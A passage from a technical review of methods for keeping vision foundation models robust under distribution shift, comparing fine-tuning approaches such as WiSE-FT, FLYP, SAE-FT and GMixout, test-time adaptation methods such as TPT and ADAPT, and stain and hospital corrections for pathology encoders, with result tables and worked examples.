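| **Average of all ten shifts** | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| **Average on familiar test images** | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

Fine-tuning beat the linear probe on only two of the ten shifts, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, both built to copy the original data. Training the classifier first and then fine-tuning the whole model gave the best average accuracy on both familiar and shifted images. It fell short only on the 30 broader groups, and that gap is within the margin of error. As the theory predicts, ordinary fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more than those of shifted images, and training the classifier first made both changes 10 to 100 times smaller.

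The argument applies only to encoders with good features for the task, and later results support this. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, fine-tuned encoders on one style of image from the DomainNet collection and tested them on three others. With the original DINO encoder, which was trained on photographs, a linear probe reached only 38.4% on the other styles. Fine-tuning after the probe raised this to 50.3%, so in this case the encoder needed to change.

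With CLIP, training the classifier first did not help. Averaged over the four training styles, this method scored 60.0% on the other styles, compared with 61.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 62.4% for the probe. Zero-shot CLIP, which Kumar and colleagues had left out of their comparison, scored 70.1%. Even the probe, which leaves the encoder unchanged, scored almost 8 points lower than that, presumably because it learned cues specific to one style. A classifier trained on narrow data is a poor starting point for fine-tuning a model that already has a good classifier built from class names.

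### Mixing the original and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues start from the zero-shot classifier instead. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes CLIP in the ordinary way and then averages each weight with its original value:

new weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

Setting α = 0 gives the zero-shot model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either. The table gives the results for the large CLIP model.

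| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 |
| Linear probe | 85.2 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 |

An equal mix of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models beats both on every test set, including ImageNet, but it loses some of CLIP's effective robustness. Recht and colleagues' formula predicts a model's ImageNet-V2 accuracy from its ImageNet accuracy. The zero-shot model exceeds its predicted accuracy by 5.7 points, the mix by 3.4 and the fine-tuned model by 1.3. These figures are rough, but they suggest that much of the mix's gain on ImageNet-V2 comes from higher overall accuracy.

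Mixing is easiest to understand when only the classifier has changed, because averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose that for a sketch of a deer the zero-shot model gives deer 8 and boar 4, and the fine-tuned model gives deer 5 and boar 6 (invented scores). The averages are 6.5 for deer and 5 for boar, so the answer is deer, the choice of the model with the larger margin between its scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model tended to have larger margins on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so each usually prevailed where it was more accurate.

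It is more surprising that averaging works for a whole network, because the average of two networks trained from different random weights usually does no better than guessing. The original and fine-tuned CLIP share a starting point, and accuracy stays high all the way along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues leave open exactly why.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining objective

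Ordinary fine-tuning replaces CLIP's matching of images and text with a classification loss. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) introduces FLYP, which turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a deer" and trains both encoders to match images with captions, as in pretraining. The paper recommends FLYP as a standard baseline but calls its success a "curious phenomenon" that still needs explaining.

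FLYP's advantage is modest in later comparisons. In figures that Morelli and colleagues collected for a smaller CLIP model, FLYP scored 1.3 points more than ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and averaged 1.5 points more across four shifted datasets, where it was still 3.8 points behind WiSE-FT. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reran FLYP on three CLIP encoders. It beat ordinary fine-tuning under shift on the two transformers but not on the ResNet, and it stayed below zero-shot accuracy on all three.

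### How far the embeddings move

Morelli and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning on ImageNet changes CLIP's embeddings. They used centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that compares how the same images are arranged relative to one another in two embedding spaces. The score is 1 if the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale. Similarity to the original embeddings was 0.40 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.83 after WiSE-FT, which mixes the original and fine-tuned weights. Averaging the original and fine-tuned embeddings gave only 0.67, so mixing the weights restores more of the original arrangement than mixing the outputs.

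To see which features had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the original embeddings. This small network describes each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something recognisable, such as a ladder or red paint. The dictionary had 2,048 directions, and each image used 16. The table also includes two methods that penalise change during training.

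| Model | Similarity to original embeddings | Original features kept | Variation the dictionary fails to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 100% | 22% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 19% | 128% |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 43% | 65% |
| Plain penalty on embedding change | 1.00 | 67% | 23% |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 78% | 25% |

A figure above 100% in the last column means that the dictionary describes the fine-tuned embeddings worse than their average would, so its list of active features is hardly reliable there. Some features may still exist in a direction that the old dictionary does not contain. The results therefore do not show that ordinary fine-tuning destroys four fifths of CLIP's learned features. The similarity score is safer evidence of a large change because it ignores rotation.

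The same pattern appears in the weights. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) divided the distance between the fine-tuned and original weights by the size of the original weights. They got 0.38 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.08 after WiSE-FT. An equal mix of the original and fine-tuned weights would have halved the distance to 0.19, so they must have used a smaller α or a different fine-tuned model.

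### Penalising the change during training

If drift does the harm, a direct remedy is to penalise it. With Δ*r* for the change in an image's embedding, the plain penalty that Morelli and colleagues tested is

loss = classification loss + λ‖Δ*r*‖²

where λ sets its strength. It treats all changes of the same size alike. Their own method, SAE-FT, uses the dictionary to distinguish between them. One part of its penalty discourages any change that the dictionary cannot describe. The other discourages features that were inactive in the original embedding:

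loss = classification loss + λ₁‖Δ*r* − *W*Δ*s*‖² + λ₂ × (average strength of newly active features)

Here Δ*s* is the change in feature strengths, and *W* converts features back into an embedding. Since exactly 16 features are active for each image, when new features are discouraged, the model adjusts the strengths of existing features instead. In one example, the original CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. After SAE-FT, the "schooner" feature was still active, but the "pirate ship" feature was stronger, and the model classified the image correctly.

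| Method, CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | Average of the four shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.3 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 72.7 | 71.4 | 49.8 | 48.5 | 60.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 53.9 | 52.2 | 64.4 |
| Plain penalty | 82.8 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 53.1 | 52.4 | 64.5 |
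| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 53.4 | 52.6 | 64.6 |

SAE-FT is 0.1 points more accurate than the plain penalty both on ImageNet and under shift, which is no more than the variation between its own training runs. Morelli and colleagues call the gain marginal and see the method's benefit as letting people inspect what has changed. The method also needs more careful tuning. When they let each image use 32 features instead of 16 without retuning the penalty, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 78.5% to 72.0%. A team that only wants accuracy can use the plain penalty.

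WiSE-FT is almost as accurate under shift as these two methods, although it keeps far fewer of the original features. Limiting drift evidently helps, but the number of original features a model keeps poorly predicts how robust it will be.

The averages can also mislead. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers this model's average score under shift by only 0.4 points, but that figure combines a gain of 9.8 points on ImageNet-V2 with losses of 6.4 on ImageNet-R and 5.5 on ImageNet-A. Fine-tuning would therefore help someone who expects photographs much like the training set but hurt someone who expects drawings and paintings.

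Yuan and colleagues found that penalties do not work equally well on every encoder. The table gives average accuracy on the shifted ImageNet sets.

| Method | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.8% | 59.4% | 43.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.4% | 54.1% | 41.6% |
| Penalty on changed weights | 47.5% | 62.4% | 42.4% |
| Penalty on changed features | 50.1% | 60.5% | 41.7% |
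| Penalty on changed outputs (FRR-FT) | 52.2% | 63.0% | 46.3% |

FRR-FT, the method the paper proposes, compares the outputs of the fine-tuned and original models on artificially altered training images. It also encourages the fine-tuned model to give the same output before and after the alteration. It was the only method tested that beat zero-shot accuracy on all three encoders. The penalty on weights did well on ViT-B/16 under shift but reached only 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet, about 6 points below ordinary fine-tuning, so it partly prevented the model from learning the task.

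### Stronger encoders have more to lose

Morelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger CLIP model and with SigLIP 2. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then average accuracy on the same four shifted sets.

| Encoder | Zero-shot | Ordinary fine-tuning | WiSE-FT | SAE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 / 59.5 | 81.3 / 59.1 | 81.7 / 64.4 | 82.9 / 64.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.6 / 72.0 | 84.7 / 65.2 | 86.1 / 75.8 | 86.5 / 76.0 |
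| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 78.5 / 71.8 | 82.8 / 60.5 | 84.8 / 72.8 | 85.3 / 73.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised SigLIP 2's accuracy on ImageNet by only 4.3 points and lowered its accuracy under shift by 11.3. On ImageNet-A, accuracy dropped from 55.2% to 37.4%. SigLIP 2's lead over the CLIP encoder of the same size on the shifted sets shrank from 12.3 points to 1.4. A developer who replaces CLIP with SigLIP 2 for its robustness and then fine-tunes it this way could lose nearly all of the benefit.

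Fine-tuning can even reverse which pretrained models are more robust. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) introduced ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark that uses several ImageNet-based test sets to compare a model's robustness before and after fine-tuning. It found that models pretrained on LAION-2B, the two-billion-image version of LAION, could end up less robust than models pretrained on smaller, curated collections. This happened when the fine-tuning set was small, as it usually is for specialised tasks. An encoder with a high zero-shot score is therefore worth protecting during fine-tuning, because the score does not guarantee that it will still be robust afterwards.

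WiSE-FT is harder to apply to encoders trained only on images, such as DINOv3, because they have no classifier built from class names to mix with the fine-tuned model. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues instead mixed a linear-probe model with one fine-tuned from that probe. Compared with standard training, this raised the accuracy of MSN, an image-only encoder, by 12.7 points at a new hospital in the Camelyon data, but lowered its score at new wildlife cameras by 5.9 points and its average on shifted ImageNet sets by 0.9 points. They did not test any DINO model this way, so DINOv3 users can try the method but have little evidence of how well it would work.

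### Training only some of the weights

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues limit the change by training a tenth of the weights at a time. Their method, GMixout, picks these weights at random and trains them for a number of steps while the others stay at reference values. It then moves the reference values halfway towards the result and picks a new random tenth. Every weight can change over the run, and the final model resembles an average of many partly trained ones.

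They compared it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and with model soups, which here average the weights of five separately fine-tuned models.

| Method, CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Average of the four shifts | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.2 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 76.4 | 46.6 | 51.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.7 | 56.5 | 73.9 | 65.0 | 47.1 | 40.0 |
| LoRA | 83.7 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
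| Model soup | 84.4 | 60.0 | 74.9 | 68.9 | 50.9 | 45.3 |
| One random tenth of the weights throughout | 83.2 | 60.5 | 74.0 | 70.4 | 49.9 | 47.7 |
| GMixout | 82.8 | 60.7 | 73.6 | 71.6 | 50.4 | 47.2 |

On ImageNet, almost all of the benefit comes from training fewer weights. Training a fixed, randomly chosen tenth of the weights gives nearly the same average as GMixout. Both remain below zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The table does not include WiSE-FT. In Morelli and colleagues' table, WiSE-FT averaged 64.4% under shift with the same encoder and lost about one point on ImageNet. The set-ups differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost four points.

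GMixout did better on DomainNet, where it averaged 72.6% on unfamiliar styles, compared with 70.1% for zero-shot CLIP, 69.4% for the fixed tenth and 61.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also uses less memory, although each training step takes longer. GMixout could train a large CLIP model on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, where the same model was too big for ordinary fine-tuning.

### When labels are few

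Most of these experiments used all of ImageNet's labelled training photographs. Singh and colleagues instead used between one and about 13 photographs per ImageNet class, 1,370 to 25,931 camera-trap pictures, and 3,000 to 30,000 Camelyon tiles. The table averages scores over these amounts. Each cell gives the score on familiar data, then the score under shift.

| Model | ImageNet | Wildlife cameras | Camelyon hospitals |
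|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.9 / 57.4 | 9.7 / 16.8 | 50.5 / 51.6 |
| CLIP, new classifier | 50.8 / 27.5 | 23.8 / 19.1 | 84.9 / 77.3 |
| DINO, new classifier | 56.7 / 22.0 | 27.4 / 19.8 | 86.9 / 84.3 |

Training a new ImageNet classifier on so few labels halved CLIP's accuracy under shift, so it would have been better not to use the labels this way. On tissue slides, zero-shot CLIP was close to guessing, and a few thousand labels helped a great deal. DINO, pretrained only on ImageNet photographs, was also 7 points better than CLIP at the new hospital, although CLIP was more robust on everyday images.

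Singh and colleagues also tried methods that had improved robustness when labels were plentiful, including probe-first training, model soups and WiSE-FT. Only WiSE-FT with CLIP gave a significant improvement on all three kinds of data and with every amount of labels. This is weaker evidence for mixing original and fine-tuned weights than it seems, because they measured improvement against MSN, a different encoder, so the result combines the effect of switching to CLIP with that of the method. On Camelyon they also used α = 1, which leaves none of the original weights in the mix, so WiSE-FT there amounted to ordinary fine-tuning that began from the zero-shot classifier.

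### Choosing the settings

Every method here has a setting, such as α, the penalty strength λ or the learning rate, that trades accuracy on the new task against accuracy under shift. Accuracy on familiar data alone is not enough to choose this setting. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with two learning rates that differed tenfold, and the resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift. Differences in such settings could explain why studies disagree about the same treatment. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP encoder in the ordinary way and got 81.3% on ImageNet and 54.1% under shift. Morelli and colleagues cite a result for the same encoder and treatment with the same ImageNet accuracy but 59.1% under shift.

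If the setting is chosen on the shifted test set, the score on that set is no longer a fair estimate of accuracy on new images. Suppose the ranger tries 11 values of α on 500 pictures from a new camera, and all 11 models are really 80% accurate. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the highest will probably be above 80% by luck. The chosen value may also work well only for that camera.

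In Kumar and colleagues' check on early stopping, choosing the learning rate and stopping point on the shifted test data raised the average from 59.3% to 61.3% for ordinary fine-tuning and from 66.2% to 67.1% for the probe. For WiSE-FT on the large CLIP model, the best α for the five-shift average gives 77.4%, half a point more than α = 0.5. Wortsman and colleagues report scores for both α = 0.5 and the best α, but they choose the best α separately for each column of their table, so no single model achieves the whole row of "optimal" scores.

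A difference of half a point is small compared with a gain of eight, but it is larger than the gap between many of the newer methods. When Morelli and colleagues raised the strength of SAE-FT's penalty from 50 to 90, ImageNet accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%, while accuracy rose by 1.1 points on ImageNet-R and 1.8 on ImageNet-A. Choosing the strength by ImageNet accuracy would favour the weakest penalty, while choosing it by accuracy on the two shifted sets would favour a stronger one. This choice changes the scores by more than SAE-FT's lead over the plain penalty.

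A fixed setting avoids this problem but may suit a task badly. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. This works well on ImageNet but less well on the wildlife and satellite pictures, where the original model adds little. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues took a middle course with GMixout. They used familiar validation data to choose how often to redraw the random tenth of the weights, and reused the DomainNet value for ImageNet. A longer interval would have raised one DomainNet result from 75.3% to 76.2%, but they kept the value they had chosen. However, they decided to train a tenth of the weights after preliminary experiments on DomainNet, so the ImageNet scores are the cleaner test.

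The ranger can imitate the shift with existing data. With 30 labelled cameras, for example, the ranger could train on pictures from 20, use five others to choose α, and make the final estimate on the last five. Trying another α requires running the model again on the second group's pictures, but no retraining. This works if future cameras differ from the current ones much as the current ones differ from each other, so it would not prepare the model for a new type of sensor.

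With only a few labelled pictures per class, there may be none to spare for such a split. An adapter computes a correction *a* to the frozen encoder's embedding *x*, and the classifier uses *x* + *ra*, rescaled to length 1. The ratio *r* acts much like α and normally needs careful tuning. Instead of choosing one group of settings, Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, trains several adapters with random learning rates, sizes and image alterations, then averages their corrections. With both CLIP and DINOv2, the average was more accurate under shift than any single adapter, and its accuracy depended much less on *r*.

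## Trials of adaptation without labels from the new setting

The ranger needs labelled pictures from several cameras to tune the settings of a fine-tuning method like those above. A new camera or hospital usually provides plenty of images but no labels. Some methods adapt to it using only the current image. Others need a batch of unlabelled images, a record of which hospital each image came from, or several scans of the same tissue. Methods that need more information have a better chance of separating the camera's effect from the subject, but that information is harder to collect.

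### One image at a time

A program can measure a model's uncertainty without labels, though not its error. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each class. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to deer, boar and fox, the entropy is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. If it assigns 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.23.

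Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), a method from 2022, adapts CLIP's text prompt to each image. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with adjustable vectors, makes many random crops of the image, and keeps the 10% on which CLIP is most confident. It then adjusts the vectors to lower the entropy of the average prediction for those crops. It restores the original prompt before the next image, so errors cannot build up from one image to the next.

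Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*, compared TPT with other methods on a CLIP ViT-B/16 encoder. TPT raised accuracy from 47.8% to 54.8% on ImageNet-A and from 74.0% to 77.1% on ImageNet-R. But the baseline was CLIP with a plain prompt, and Morelli and colleagues list 77.7% on ImageNet-R for an unadapted CLIP of the same size, so better prompts alone could probably have achieved the second gain. TPT also took 9 hours and 45 minutes to process ImageNet's test images, compared with 8 minutes for plain CLIP. Predictions can also become more confident but less accurate. On images with artificial Gaussian noise, TPT lowered accuracy from 13.3% to 10.6%.

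In pathology, stain normalization also works on single images, given a fixed reference image. Reinhard's method matches the average and spread of the colours to those of the reference. Macenko's method first estimates the colours of the two dyes, *H* and *E*, and the amounts *h* and *e* in each pixel, so that

light absorbed by the pixel (on a log scale) = *hH* + *eE*

It then redraws the pixel with the reference's dye colours. Neither method corrects differences in sharpness or compression. Matching average colours can also hide disease. A tile full of tumour cells has more blue-purple nuclei than a healthy one, and Reinhard's method may treat the extra blue as a staining error.

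*Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) found that Macenko stain normalization reduced the slide-specific part of the embeddings by 5.5% (CONCH) to 20.5% (PLIP). It also reduced the disease-specific part, but by less. *SemaNorm* (2026) reports that conventional normalization shifts the embeddings even of encoders that resist staining differences, and suggests that the process may change more than colour.

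Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, tested whether stain normalization helps a classifier. In ordinary tests on a new hospital, Macenko's method made the results slightly better in some cases and slightly worse in others. They then created an extreme shortcut by taking all the normal training tiles from one Dutch hospital and all the tumour tiles from another, and reversing the arrangement in the test set. Without normalization, the AUC of probes on pathology encoders fell to nearly 0, meaning that they ranked the normal tile above the tumour tile in almost every pair. Normalization raised the AUC considerably but did not solve the problem.

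The paper's own method, GLMP, avoids the shortcut by instructing a language model to describe groups of similar tiles while ignoring colour and brightness. A text encoder then turns the descriptions into embeddings. On the Dutch slides, GLMP's accuracy did not fall even with the reversed test set. But on lung slides from familiar hospitals, some ordinary encoders were more accurate, so the descriptions probably leave out some useful detail.

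### A batch or stream of images

Tent, published in 2020, made entropy minimization popular. It takes a batch of unlabelled images and adjusts the scale and shift of the network's normalization layers to make its predictions more confident, which lowers their entropy. Unlike TPT, it keeps the changes for the next batch. The method can work well if most predictions are already right. But entropy is also zero when a network labels every picture "deer" with complete confidence, so a long run can end with the network giving every image the same label.

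ADAPT, Zhang, Kim and colleagues' method, needs no gradient training. It treats the embeddings of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own centre μ and assumes that all the clouds have the same shape, described by a covariance matrix Σ. The score for an embedding *x* is

score = μᵀΣ⁻¹*x* − ½ μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the embeddings vary a lot within a class. Each class's centre starts at the embedding of the class description. As images arrive, ADAPT stores up to 16 per predicted class, keeping those with the most confident predictions. The new centre is 90% the average embedding of these images and 10% the text embedding. The final answer combines the score with CLIP's zero-shot probability and the similarity to the stored images.

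| Method, CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, plain prompt | 66.7 | 60.9 | 74.0 | 46.1 | 47.8 |
| TPT | 69.0 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 48.0 | 54.8 |
| ADAPT, images one after another | 70.9 | 64.6 | 80.7 | 53.1 | 63.3 |
| ADAPT, all images available at once | 71.6 | 65.6 | 80.6 | 53.9 | 63.8 |

When images arrive one at a time, ADAPT raises average accuracy over the five sets from 59.1% to 66.5%. Part of this gain comes from the GPT-written class descriptions that ADAPT starts with. With the plain prompt, it averages 64.7%, so adaptation alone adds 5.6 points. ADAPT took 1 hour and 11 minutes on ImageNet, about an eighth of TPT's time.

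ADAPT needs its stored images. When Zhang, Kim and colleagues removed them but still updated Σ, the average fell to 49.6%, well below zero-shot CLIP. The assumption of identically shaped Gaussian clouds can also be wrong. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures, ADAPT scored 68.2%, but a version that estimated the clouds from the true labels scored only 56.5%. Those better estimates should have raised the score if the clouds had the assumed shape.

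### When few classes appear

ADAPT assumes that all classes are equally common. This suits ImageNet, which has the same number of test images for each class, but not a camera trap, where two species often account for most of the pictures. A standard Gaussian classifier would add the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score, but here nobody knows the frequencies in advance.

An invented example shows how the centres can go wrong. Suppose the ranger's list includes deer and fox, but no foxes live near the new camera. Each embedding is a single number. The text embeddings are 1 for deer and −1 for fox, so the dividing line is at 0. Six deer pictures arrive, with embeddings of −0.4, −0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.4 and 1.6. The program stores the two most confident pictures for each predicted class, then moves the centres as ADAPT does.

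| | Centre for fox | Centre for deer | Dividing line | Deer labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | −1 | 1 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| After adaptation | −0.37 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 2 of 6 |

The two stored "foxes" are unclear pictures of deer. They pull the fox centre towards the deer, so two more deer are misclassified as foxes. ADAPT's use of the zero-shot probabilities would reduce this effect, but the stored images would still be mislabelled.

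StatA, another method in the comparison, is designed for batches that contain only some of the possible classes. The StatA paper reports that earlier methods often fell below zero-shot accuracy on such batches. But StatA also did worse than unadapted CLIP on artificially corrupted images, scoring 22.4% compared with 25.5%.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues varied the order of the images. ADAPT averaged 65.4% on the ImageNet sets when the images with the least confident predictions came first, 66.5% in random order and 66.8% with the most confident first. The differences are small, but every class still appeared in the stream, whereas a real camera may record deer for weeks before the first boar. Before relying on such a method, the ranger should run it on a labelled stretch of old pictures in their original order and compare it with the unadapted model.

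### Knowing which hospital a slide came from

Methods that align embeddings between hospitals have a similar weakness. *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading* (2026) describes two simple methods. Mean matching gives the embeddings from two hospitals the same average, and CORAL also matches their covariance. ComBat, a batch correction method from genetics, estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the embeddings, then reverses both changes. ComBat requires a record of which hospital each slide came from, and enough slides from each hospital to estimate the effect.

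Subtracting a hospital's average is safe only if the hospitals see similar patients. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for cancer and 0 for benign tissue, with no hospital effect at all. After the program subtracts each hospital's average, the values are:

| Share of cancers, hospitals A and B | Cancer, A | Benign, A | Cancer, B | Benign, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
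| 80% and 20% | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | – | – | 0 |

In the second row, the smallest gap between cancer and benign tissue falls from 1 to 0.4. In the third, the disease signal disappears. ComBat can use known diagnoses when it estimates the hospital effect, but none are available for a new hospital. Even with diagnoses, ComBat could not separate the hospital effect from the disease effect in the third row.

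Early results were encouraging. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* describes ComBat as a promising way to reduce hospital effects in slide embeddings. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) also reported that correction reduced hospital-driven errors in PathoROB but did not eliminate them.

A later test of ComBat was less favourable. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, applied it to every combination of six pathology encoders, four datasets and two ways of combining tiles into a slide prediction. As in PathoROB, they made hospital and diagnosis increasingly correlated in training. They then averaged accuracy over the range of correlations. ComBat lowered this average in 34 of the 48 combinations. The mean change was only −0.63 points, but average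 accuracy rose in nine of 12 combinations on Camelyon and fell in 11 of 12 on TCGA breast cancer.

CONCH and KEEP, the two encoders that had resisted the shortcut best, lost the most on the TCGA slides, at 4 to 8.5 points. This suggests that ComBat removed useful information from embeddings that needed little correction. But the dataset has only 39 slides of the rarer cancer type, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

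Another approach trains a small network, or adapter, alongside a classifier that learns to identify the hospital. A reversed training signal pushes the adapter to make that harder. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang (2026) reports that such an adapter maintained or improved disease classification. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that a similar method generally worsened results at new hospitals. Both methods need labels for which hospital each training image came from.

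Nguyen and Ho report in *fmMAP* that their correction raised the robustness index of all eight encoders they tested, and that accuracy in identifying the tissue also improved. The two improvements together are better evidence for the correction than a higher index alone.

### SPECTRA and repeated images of the same tissue

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, which retrains pathology encoders on repeated images of the same tissue, like those in Thiringer and colleagues' scanner study. The images come from PLISM, a public dataset made from a block of small samples from 46 human tissue types. PLISM's makers cut the block into thin sections, stained them in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners, which gave 91 versions of each of 16,278 locations.

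SPECTRA's developers trained on ten of the stains and five of the scanners, which make 50 combinations. The other 41 combinations each include at least one stain or scanner that was not used in this training.

Each training step takes two combinations, such as stain 1 on scanner A and stain 2 on scanner B, and 900 locations. For a tile from the first combination, the encoder has to pick out the same location among the 900 tiles from the second. If *s* is the cosine similarity to the correct tile and *s*ⱼ the similarity to tile *j*, the loss is, apart from some extra weights,

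loss = −ln [ exp(*s*/0.07) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/0.07) ]

where the sum runs over all 900 candidates. Since they share one stain and one scanner, those features cannot help the encoder to find the match. It has to use the tissue. With just one wrong candidate, similarities of 0.90 for the match and 0.85 for the other give the match a probability of 67% and a loss of 0.40. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.60, the probability rises to 99% and the loss falls to 0.01.

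SPECTRA keeps the encoder's original weights fixed and trains LoRA adapters, which replace a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *A* has only 32 rows and *B* has 32 columns. The adapters contain 2.7% to 4.4% as many weights as the encoder. After training, the developers add each *BA* to its original matrix, so the encoder runs as fast as before.

The table shows the results for seven encoders. The robustness index is the average over three PathoROB datasets. The gene activity column gives the correlation between measured activity and activity predicted from the image, on the HEST benchmark. The last column is the average AUC over 38 tasks, such as predicting mutations or tumour grade, on cancer slides from the CPTAC collection.

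| Encoder | Robustness index | Gene activity | AUC on 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 0.375 → 0.391 | 0.649 → 0.687 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 0.383 → 0.395 | 0.660 → 0.678 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 0.414 → 0.424 | 0.675 → 0.698 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 0.395 → 0.412 | 0.664 → 0.690 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 0.415 → 0.423 | 0.673 → 0.690 |
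| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 0.406 → 0.408 | 0.661 → 0.684 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 0.403 → 0.409 | 0.679 → 0.688 |

The index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366, with the largest gains for the least robust encoders. This is not an independent test, because the developers used PathoROB to decide which training step to keep. Selecting the step this way probably explains little of the largest gain, because Phikon-v2 still scored between 0.80 and 0.82 in a side experiment where they stopped training at a fixed step and tried several batch designs.

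Gene activity and the 38 tasks were not used to make that choice, so results on them are better evidence that the new encoders are useful. The gains there are much smaller, and an average AUC below 0.70 means many of these tasks remain difficult.

The encoders also became better at matching images of the same location under combinations of stain and scanner they had not trained on. The share of correct matches among 256 candidates rose from 56–83% to 88–93% when the stain changed, and from 75–98% to over 99% when the scanner changed. But the locations were the same as in training, so this tests new stains and scanners only on familiar tissue.

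Calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, got worse on average for four of the seven encoders. For three of these, the change was larger than the variation between training runs. A classifier that is 90% confident on a group of tiles but right on only 75% has an error of 15 points on that group. On BACH, a breast cancer dataset with only 132 test images, UNI2-h's average error of this kind rose from 8.4 to 23.4 points, even though its classification improved. Most of the overall deterioration came from another small breast dataset. Still, a hospital that uses a fixed cut-off would need to reset it after replacing an encoder with its SPECTRA version.

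### Other methods that compare scanners

Three related methods differ in how much data they need and how thoroughly their developers tested them.

| Method | Images used to learn the correction | Needed at a new hospital | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScanGen | 54 lung specimens on six scanners | Nothing extra | One mutation, 224 other specimens on the same scanners |
| SPECTRA | One tissue block, 50 stain and scanner combinations | Nothing extra | Seven encoders, many tasks |
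| Filiot and colleagues' method | Undisclosed | Nothing extra | Ten encoders, many tasks |
| One-slide calibration | 32 slides per training run, on up to five scanners | Other regions of the same slide | Distances between embeddings, 48 slides |

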